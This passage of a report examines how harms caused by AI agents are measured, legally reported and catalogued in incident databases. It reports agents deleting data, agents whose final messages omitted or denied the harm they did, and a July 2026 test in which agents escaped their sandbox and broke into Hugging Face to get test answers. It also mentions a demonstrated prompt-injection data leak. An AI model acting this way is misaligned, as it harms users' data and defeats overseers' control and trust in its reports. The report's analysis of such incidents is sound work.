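The study cannot show whether agents make these mistakes more often than people, because no people took part. To find out, researchers would have to give engineers the same tasks and hazards. They would also have to hide the purpose of the experiment, because engineers who knew that researchers were watching for deletions would be unusually careful.

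Wang and colleagues also looked for the causes of individual mistakes. They stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with nothing changed and five times under each of several edits. One edit removed the task's request for the step, and another added a warning about the hazard. They counted an edit as identifying a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

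Of the 118 sessions with at least one known cause, 62 had more than one, which supports the engineers who object to naming just one. In 63 sessions the task had asked for the harmful step, and in 53 the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42, the agent had seen the hazard and went ahead anyway, and none of the edits prevented the harm.

An agent's own explanation is little help with attribution. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

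The researchers also recreated the Kiro deletion, and no model repeated it in the version that used simulated cloud tools. This does not vindicate Amazon, because public reports describe the destructive step but little of what came before it, and the researchers had to guess the instructions and earlier output that led the agent there. Amazon could run a much better test with its own logs.

### Why these are not harm rates in real use

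The 18 to 33 percent figures describe sessions in which the researchers had deliberately placed a hazard that had already led to a reported incident. Most real sessions presumably contain no such hazard. To estimate how often agents do this kind of harm in use, one also needs the share of sessions that contain one:

harm rate in use ≈ share of sessions with a hazard × chance of harm when there is one

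If an agent does harm in 25 percent of sessions that contain a hazard, its overall harm rate is one in 400 sessions when one session in 100 contains a hazard, and one in 40,000 when one in 10,000 does. ROGUE-AI does not estimate what share of sessions contain a hazard.

The chance of harm may also differ in real products. The researchers ran 10 of the replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with nobody supervising. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions. All six harmful sessions replicated the same incident, in which an agent copied placeholders for files stored in the cloud and then deleted the originals. In the SaaStr replication, both products stopped to ask for permission.

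The researchers chose the incidents to cover many types of failure, not in proportion to how often each type happens. If file deletions are a hundred times as common as mistaken payments, an average that gives the two similar weight will not match what users experience.

### The deleted television season

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the season's start from November 22 to 2027 so that editors could re-edit it from the raw footage.

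Other outlets treated the same claim differently that day. The headline of Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) presented the agent's role as fact, although TV4 had confirmed only a technical breakdown and did not know of any AI involvement. Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), published eight minutes later, mentioned only the breakdown in its headline. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) presented the claim as a question that afternoon.

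*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved. Programme director Mia Lindqvist also said that a backup had failed. The deletion and the failed backup were both but-for causes of the loss, because a working backup would have saved the edited episodes.

The original version of the story kept circulating after TV4 denied it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* opens by saying that an agent deleted the work and gives TV4's finding further down. The summary under the headline of *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) mentions human error, but the article itself attributes the deletion to an agent. A person or program building a catalogue from headlines and opening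 lines could easily record the incident as an agent harm. Wang and colleagues list it as one of their two contradicted reports.

TV4 used "human error" to mean that AI was not involved at all, whereas Amazon, which blamed "user error", conceded that an AI tool was involved but denied that it was the cause. If TV4 is right, the deletion fails all three tests of cause and should not be included in any count of agent harms. TV4 investigated the anonymous claim before rejecting it, so its finding is better evidence than the claim, though server logs would be better still.

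### The November 2026 outages

A week of outages in November 2026 raised a harder question, which is how far back along a chain of events a count should go. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations for the Associated Press:

- Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on November 11. The company blamed a failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
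- A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on November 13.
- United Airlines had a system outage on November 16, and a software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase the same day.
- On November 17, an internal update interrupted Apple's services, Marriott had a technical problem with sign-ins, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed during maintenance.

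Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". It did not say what the network fix was for, so outsiders cannot rule out an indirect connection. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked.

The NSA outage has the clearest connection to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, had not come back up as expected after patching. Several other sources gave the same explanation, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the disruption lasted three days.

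*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a source confirmed the patching explanation, but that it was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaw. Even if AI found it, a person might have found it soon afterwards, and the same patch could have caused the same outage.

Uncertainty grows with each link in the causal chain, even when each link is likely. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the patch caused the outage. If it did, there is an 80 percent chance that AI found the flaw, and if both are true, a 70 percent chance that nobody else would have found it in time to cause a similar outage. The probability that AI's discovery was a but-for cause is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent.

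Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, describes hurried patching as the real story behind several of the outages. The public explanations support this for only one of them. The prediction in Barmann's title is more plausible, because more discoveries mean more urgent patches, and some patches break things. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, uses a broader label in the headline. The number of "AI" outages that week depends on how broad the label is:

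| Counting rule | Outages that qualify | Count |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own action broke the service | None reported | 0 |
| An official blamed the patching of PHP, in which AI had helped find flaws | NSA | 1 |
| The outage followed an upgrade, update or patch of any kind | Microsoft, Apple and NSA | 3 |
| The outage was part of that week's cluster | Those three, the FAA, United, JPMorgan Chase and Marriott | 7 |

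Zero is the most defensible of these counts for a harm rate of deployed agents. At the NSA, finding the flaw did no damage, and the systems failed to restart after people decided to install the patch. AI may still have been a contributing factor, and a wider count could include the incident, especially under a law such as the EU's AI Act, which covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly".

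A wider count would also need a fair comparison. Patches for flaws found by people also break systems, so outages per patch might be the same whoever found the flaw. If the PHP patches stopped attackers from breaking into other systems, a count that included the NSA outage but not the prevented break-ins would make AI's search for flaws look more harmful than it was.

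## Which harms the law requires to be reported

Companies must now report some AI incidents to the authorities. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The reporting thresholds exclude most of the agent harms described so far, so a harm rate that used these reports as its numerator would leave out most of those harms.

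### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it does certain sensitive work, such as screening job applicants or prioritising emergency patients, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk.

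The provider must report every serious incident to a national authority. Article 3(49) of the Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

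The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and its examples include misclassifications and temporary downtime. Nearly every mistake an agent makes would fit this description, so the duty to report depends almost entirely on the harm that follows.

The bar for health is fairly low, since one patient who needs a hospital stay is enough. The bar for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible damage include a power substation that would take years to replace and essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity for a day, the blackout would not meet this condition, though it would still be a serious incident if someone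 died.

Whether lost records count therefore depends on whether the backups work, and the provider may have to report before anyone knows. The deadline for reporting harm to infrastructure is two days, and the Commission wants an initial report by then if it is still unclear whether the damage is permanent. PocketOS, the car-rental software company, got its data back about three days after an agent deleted it. In the same situation, a provider whose system served a hospital network might have to report a loss that later proved temporary. Anyone counting such reports would need to check how each case ended.

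The Act's clause on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious". The Commission still reads it narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a hiring system that excludes people by ethnicity.

Under the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost is not decisive, but it should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. This threshold is €1,000 for a €20,000 car and €1 million for a €20 million machine, so a €900,000 repair to the machine would fall below it. The draft does not settle whether data counts as property, and a database that a company built for itself has no purchase price for calculating the threshold.

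### Indirect causes and user errors

The Commission uses a version of the but-for test that requires only a reasonable likelihood that the incident caused the harm. The cause can also be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor relies on the result to make a wrong diagnosis. By the same logic, Meta could not rule out its agent as a cause of the March data exposure just because an employee carried out the agent's advice.

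The draft also limits causation to the intended use of a system and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, which excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". Amazon blamed the Kiro deletion on an engineer's overly broad permissions. Kiro is not a high-risk system, but a provider of one could make the same argument to avoid reporting. The argument would be weak by now, because users have given agents too much access often enough for providers to expect it. However, the provider makes the initial judgement and has an interest in finding that the exclusion applies.

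These interpretations are provisional. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on September 26. The accompanying notice, *AI Act* (2025), set a November 7 deadline for comments. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether the 5 percent marker or the exclusion for user errors will remain. The draft also leaves some examples blank, including one on medical devices.

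### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The ordinary deadline for reporting an incident under Article 73 is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it. The deadline is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries.

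The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the resulting duties. These sections now apply from December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

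Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the reporting duty formally began on the original date. In practice it seems to bind almost nobody yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the change was final, listed incident reporting among the rules due for delay. The firm was wrong about Article 73's formal start date, though probably right about the practical effect.

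The exemption for older systems could distort the statistics for years. If a company first sells a hiring system in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the system may never come under Article 73. The EU also applies the exemption to new copies of the same model, though providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Suppose 1,000 high-risk systems cause 100 serious incidents every year. If the share of systems covered by the reporting duty rises from 10 to 60 percent as companies replace old products, reports would rise from about 10 to 60 a year with no change in the harm.

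If another EU law already requires an equivalent report, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance applies this exception to AI that helps run water, gas, electricity and digital infrastructure, where operators report to cybersecurity authorities under the NIS2 directive. Most irreversible infrastructure failures might therefore be missing from Article 73 reports, even though the Act's definition expressly covers them. Another passage in the draft treats such failures as serious incidents under the AI Act, so the final guidance will need to resolve the inconsistency.

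### The separate duty for the most capable models

Another EU duty relevant to agents has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office "without undue delay". They have this duty whether or not a customer uses the model in a high-risk system.

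The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so the details for models come from separate guidelines and a code of practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code is voluntary but that the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Under the code, a provider updates its report at least every four weeks while an incident continues and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a reporting template on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

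Model providers can report only the incidents they know about, and they may not know about much of the harm. For example, PocketOS used Anthropic's model through another company's product, Cursor, so Anthropic could easily have learned of the deletion from the news.

An incident in July 2026 tested this duty and the American laws. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

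Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. They argue that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. Its questions included how many incidents there were and which places in the EU they affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If the Commission had to ask for the number of incidents, the reports it already had probably did not give it a reliable count.

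### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained with a very large amount of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
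- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

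*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now use an identical definition. A researcher could therefore combine reports from the three states after removing duplicates, which is rarely possible with companies' own severity levels.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt, so it is the only one that might have covered the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every available means to solve the task. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape, which is a reason to report the attack. But the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it is hard to show that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would often need a thorough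 investigation to settle these questions, and Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on the findings of an investigation that the report itself should prompt.

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York announced a 72-hour deadline when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

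California's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

The law exempts the individual reports from California's public-records act, so outsiders cannot obtain them. From January 1, 2027, the Office must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information. This report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It will cover only incidents that the Office has reviewed, so a low number could reflect few incidents, few reports or few reviews.

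### Four events under each law

The table shows how these rules would apply to four events if all the postponed rules were already in effect and every system ran on a model that the EU and state laws cover. Three of the events are modelled on the PocketOS, Amazon and Meta cases. In the medical case, the patient suffers serious harm.

| Event | EU, high-risk systems | EU, systemic-risk models | California and New York |
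|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's database, which the company later recovers | No; the agent is not high-risk | Probably not; none of the four harms occurred | No; nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion |
| A coding agent causes a 13-hour outage of a billing tool | No; the agent is not high-risk | No; the tool is not critical infrastructure and it came back | No; same reasons |
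| An in-house agent's advice exposes data to other employees for two hours | No; the agent is not high-risk | Possibly, if the exposure seriously infringed many people's privacy rights | No; nobody was injured |
| A triage system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a doctor follows it | Yes, unless the system is a medical device | Probably yes; the model indirectly led to serious harm | No; a wrong answer is not a loss of control |

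Only the medical case is a clear candidate for reporting, and an exception may cover it. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, because device makers already report injuries under other rules. Software that sorts patients will often be a medical device, so the injury would often be missing from the Article 73 reports.

Slightly different facts could change some answers. If the deleted database held a hospital's patient records, no backup existed and the agent was part of a high-risk system, the deletion could be a serious and irreversible disruption. The billing tool's outage would still not be reportable if it lasted 13 weeks instead of 13 hours.

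Older laws might apply to some of these events. If the exposed data belonged to people in Europe, the company might have to notify a data-protection authority under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. NIS2 also covers incidents that could severely disrupt an essential service, so it can include near misses. Since September 11, 2026, makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU must report severe security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the deadlines: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. But these laws group events by what happened to data, services or products, so an authority could file a report about an agent's mistake as an ordinary data breach.

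### The case for a high threshold

The Commission defends its focus on serious incidents on the grounds that authorities could otherwise receive many reports about events that need no action from them. The concern is reasonable for agents, which can make small mistakes in very large numbers. If people in the EU ran ten million agent sessions a day and one in 40,000 did some harm, there would be 250 reports a day, or about 91,000 a year. At an hour each, reviewing them would occupy about 50 officials full-time, and most of the reports would concern minor harms, such as wrong refunds or deleted files that were later restored.

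Arnold and Llerena reply that a law limited to mass casualties and enormous losses would give the government little new information. The government would hear about an AI system killing 50 people even if no law required a report. They would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards even when no harm had followed, and they argue that covering a wider range of events is practical if each report is short. Their proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It might also cover an agent that ignored an instruction not to delete anything, but probably not one that entered the wrong refund.

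The Commission's objection is much stronger against individual reports than against totals. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reporting and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. A company could, for example, send one table each quarter with the number of deletions, outages and exposures its agents had caused, and write detailed reports only for the worst cases. An official could read the table in an hour, however many events it covered. To turn those totals into harm rates, the company would also have to report how many sessions its agents had run, which neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires.

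## What public incident databases can show

Because the law doesn't require most agent harms to be reported, researchers usually count them using public incident databases. Volunteers, researchers or computer programs compile these from news stories and other published documents. The databases mostly contain high-level information because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, the companies that build and run the agents keep the detailed records.

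### How four databases count

The AI Incident Database gathers all reports of an event into one record, such as Incident 1442 for the Kiro interruption. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also covers public disputes and other kinds of automation. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's records. The tracker adds no incidents of its own.

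Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted the records in the first two databases on June 17, 2026. The OECD figure is the number of entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) took from the monitor. The AIAAIC harm categories come from *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An event or connected episode | An incident or controversy | A cluster of news stories about one event | A record in the AI Incident Database |
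| What gets in | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played an important part | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Actual harm, or events that could plausibly lead to it | Whatever the AI Incident Database accepts |
| Coding of harm | No severity rank in the core record | Nine types of harm with 69 subtypes | Type and severity, assigned by a language model | 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each type of harm, assigned by a language model |
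| Source | Published reports that editors review | Mostly media coverage, with human curation | News articles | The AI Incident Database's reports |
| Records | 1,505 | 2,249 | 7,027 | About 1,600 |

Adding these numbers together would count many events twice. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* pools 9,705 entries from the first three databases without removing events that appear in more than one. The OECD's monitor supplied 72 percent of the entries, so any pattern in the pool mostly reflects that monitor's rules.

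Each database misses much of what the others contain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC records with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six incidents in both. The overlap may be larger, because two databases can give the same event different titles.

Even finding the agent incidents within a database is difficult. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched by product name, tag and title, and ended up with 695 incidents. They then checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not returned, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total.

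### What the AI Incident Database accepts

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to ask before they create a record. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the harm? Did the event do harm, or nearly do so? Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The database applies a loose but-for test of causation, so the AI system need not be the only or even the main cause. Amazon's argument about the engineer's broad permissions would therefore not exclude the Kiro interruption. Editors also do not decide whether an allegation is true, so a record is evidence that a published source made the allegation.

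A near miss qualifies only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If an engineer happened to see an agent about to delete a live database and disconnected the agent, editors could record a near miss. If a lock built into the system blocked the deletion, they usually would not, because the safeguard had worked as designed.

### The OECD's definitions in use

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident for the OECD as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

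- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses, such as the blocked deletion that the AI Incident Database would usually leave out. Under the OECD's definition of an incident, financial loss counts as harm to property. That definition sets no minimum amount of harm, unlike the EU's definition of a serious incident, but the OECD has separate categories for serious incidents and disasters.

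The OECD monitor uses language models to apply these definitions to news stories. It labelled the overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on September 3, 2026 an incident. The AI-generated explanation states that nobody had reported physical harm or a violation of the law, but it gives the relevant part of the definition as "disruption of operation of AI systems impacting users", where the real definition refers to critical infrastructure. The label would be correct if a customer had lost money. The entry lists the type of harm as "Economic/Property", but the explanation mentions no financial loss.

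On the reported facts, editors of the AI Incident Database would ordinarily leave out the September outage, which is listed as one incident in the monitor. Atherton and McGregor write that thousands of complaints may show that an outage was widespread, but not that it did harm. They require a documented consequence, such as an interruption of emergency care or a material financial loss.

Incident 1442 is a borderline case under this rule, because the known harm was 13 hours without a spending tool. Editors created the record about six months before this version of the guide, and the guide allows exceptions.

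The OECD's category of hazards is wider still, because it includes forecasts as well as events. One entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*, covers a security company's warning that businesses were adopting agents faster than they could control them. The OECD classed the warning as a hazard and noted that no harm had occurred. Anyone who used the monitor's combined total of incidents and hazards as the numerator of a harm rate would count this press coverage as an event.

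How the monitor processes news also affects the count. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models first classify an event from a summary and then classify each article about it. The event gets the most common label among its articles. If two of three articles about an agent's mistake focus on what might have happened, the monitor can label an incident a hazard.

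A program adds articles to an event for up to four days, and articles published after that are likely to appear as a separate event. The program writes the event's summary when it first adds the event, which may be why the entry on Amazon's March outages leaves out the company's denial. The methodology gives the monitor's average output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or about 3,700 and 11,000 a year.

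Some entries do not correspond to single events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the monitor tends to include composite stories and the AI Incident Database sometimes puts closely related events under one title. Atherton and McGregor also let editors keep separate records for a campaign and an event within it.

### How reliable the classifications are

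People do not agree closely on how severe the incidents in the MIT tracker are. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, which the report calls "fair". The reviewers then agreed on a joint rating for each incident.

Several language models matched these joint ratings at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other. The comparison probably favored the models, because mistakes by either reviewer lowered the reviewers' agreement with each other, while discussion had probably removed some of those mistakes from the joint ratings. The sample was also small, and the researchers plan a larger study. MIT's scale runs in the opposite direction to companies' severity levels, with 5 as the worst score.

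Sorting incidents by type has similar problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the available categories overlap, so reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports that a second classification of 46 agent incidents reproduced only 26 percent of the labels assigned by the people who collected the incidents.

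### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases rarely record what an agent was able to do or whether it acted by itself. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a catalogue with these details. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. This could have affected which events they collected and how they labelled them. However, they do not use the registry to argue that agents are dangerous, and they repeatedly warn readers not to calculate failure rates from it.

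Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a supporting quotation, and set aside another 52 leads that lacked such a source.

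A record can describe one deletion, a campaign of attacks or a flaw that nobody has exploited. Each record counts once, however many people were affected. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked them all. The second person could see the first person's labels, so the check does not measure how often independent raters would agree.

The registry separates three questions that other counts often combine. The first is what causal role the AI system played. The agent itself acted in 380 records, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on the AI's output in 36. The other two records describe only a response that someone elicited from a system. Amazon's wiki incident, in which an engineer followed bad advice, would presumably belong among the 36.

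Kumar and colleagues use another label for realized harm, such as the deletion of SaaStr's database on Replit. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Kumar and colleagues label this a demonstrated capability, because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

The third label is the disclosure route, or how the event became public:

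| Disclosure route | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw or threat that someone reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Only five of the researchers' 285 reports and demonstrations involved realized harm, which is unsurprising because researchers usually try to expose flaws without hurting anyone. One of the five was a demonstration that ran the researchers' code on the computers of 16 people who had not consented.

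The share of records with realized harm depends heavily on which records one includes:

| Records included | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 184 of 487 | 38% |
| The agent acted | 124 of 380 | 33% |
| The agent acted and used generative AI | 81 of 336 | 24% |
| The same, without the largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| The same, without the ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |

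Limiting the count to generative AI removes 44 records about autonomous physical machines, 43 of which involved realized harm. The largest source of the 336 generative-agent records is Embrace The Red, an independent security-research site, with 75. None of those 75 involved realized harm, so excluding them raises the share of records with realized harm from 24 to 31 percent.

Disputes over causation also affect the figures. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of the 487 records as having a debatable causal role. Among records in which an agent acted, the share with realized harm could range from 27 to 42 percent, depending on how these cases were classified. They calculated the lower bound by excluding debatable cases with realized harm from that group and including those without it, and the upper bound by doing the opposite.

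These percentages don't measure how likely an agent's action is to do harm. If a researcher published 100 more harmless demonstrations, the share for generative agents would fall from 24 to 19 percent (81 of 436) without any agent becoming safer.

### Why the figures do not show an effect of autonomy

Among the 336 generative-agent records, the share with realized harm rises from 8 percent for assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues explain that the groups also became public in different ways, so the rise does not by itself show that more autonomy makes agents more harmful. The next table uses their figures and combines the four disclosure routes into two.

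| Autonomy during the event | All records with realized harm | Attacks and failures in use | Reported flaws and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Asks for approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, more than three-quarters of the events in real use involved harm, while very few of the researchers' findings did. Researchers' reports and demonstrations make up 92 percent of the records about assistants but only 44 percent of those about fully autonomous systems. This accounts for most of the difference in the share of records involving harm, which is 8 percent for assistants and 54 percent for fully autonomous systems.

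Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every autonomy group had the same mix of disclosure routes. The adjusted shares were 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent from the least to the most autonomous group, so they did not rise steadily with autonomy.

This does not show that autonomy is harmless. If fully autonomous agents have more accidents, more of their records will come from accidents, and adjusting for disclosure route would hide part of that effect. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to know how much work agents did at each level of autonomy and how often harm followed.

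### What gets an event into a database

None of these databases record how much people use each agent, so they can't show harm rates on their own. Suppose one coding agent appears in 40 records and another in 10. If people use the first agent a hundred times as much, it may be far safer despite its longer list of incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure.

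The counts also depend on how likely each event is to be recorded. According to Atherton and McGregor, the AI Incident Database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. Harms inside private organisations are more likely to be missing. The OECD treats its own data as partly a record of media attention, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

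A company that invites researchers to report flaws can also look worse than one that discourages them, and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in the Agent Incident Registry. Safeguards that work seldom appear in it. For 390 of the 487 cases, the records contain no information on how safeguards performed, so they cannot show which safeguards prevent harm.

The choice of sources can determine which problems appear common. The OWASP analysis, which tests a ranking of security risks in AI applications, uses 6,639 labelled incidents. Of these, 6,297 are technical advisories from software vulnerability databases, and only 342 are news-style entries from AIAAIC. Security flaws dominate the collection because software engineers have long published them.

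News outlets cover some kinds of AI incident more than others. A convincing fake video is easier to report than an agent that has quietly corrupted a company's files. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

### One developer's private log

A private log gives some idea of which agent failures never become public. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a private collection of files for job applications, language study and personal deadlines, which three AI agent tools edited every day. The policy was to record every agent failure that could happen again. The log contained 118 failures, 115 of them from a six-week period.

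Most of the 118 failures in the log were minor. The largest group was 48 cases of out-of-date documentation, 35 of which came from a single day of audits. Without that day, the log would have had 83 failures, so the count in a private log also depends on how hard people look for failures.

But six of the failures were destructive or risky actions, and another four put secrets or privacy at risk. In one case, an agent ran a command that wiped unsaved notes. In another, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file and then copied it into the log entry about the removal.

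Six destructive or risky actions in about six weeks is roughly 52 a year. At that rate, ten people would record about 520 a year, more than the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues found worldwide for a period of more than four years. The comparison is rough, because some of the six actions may have done no harm and one unusually careful record-keeper is not representative. Still, far more than ten people use coding agents every day, so public databases very probably contain a tiny fraction of such failures.

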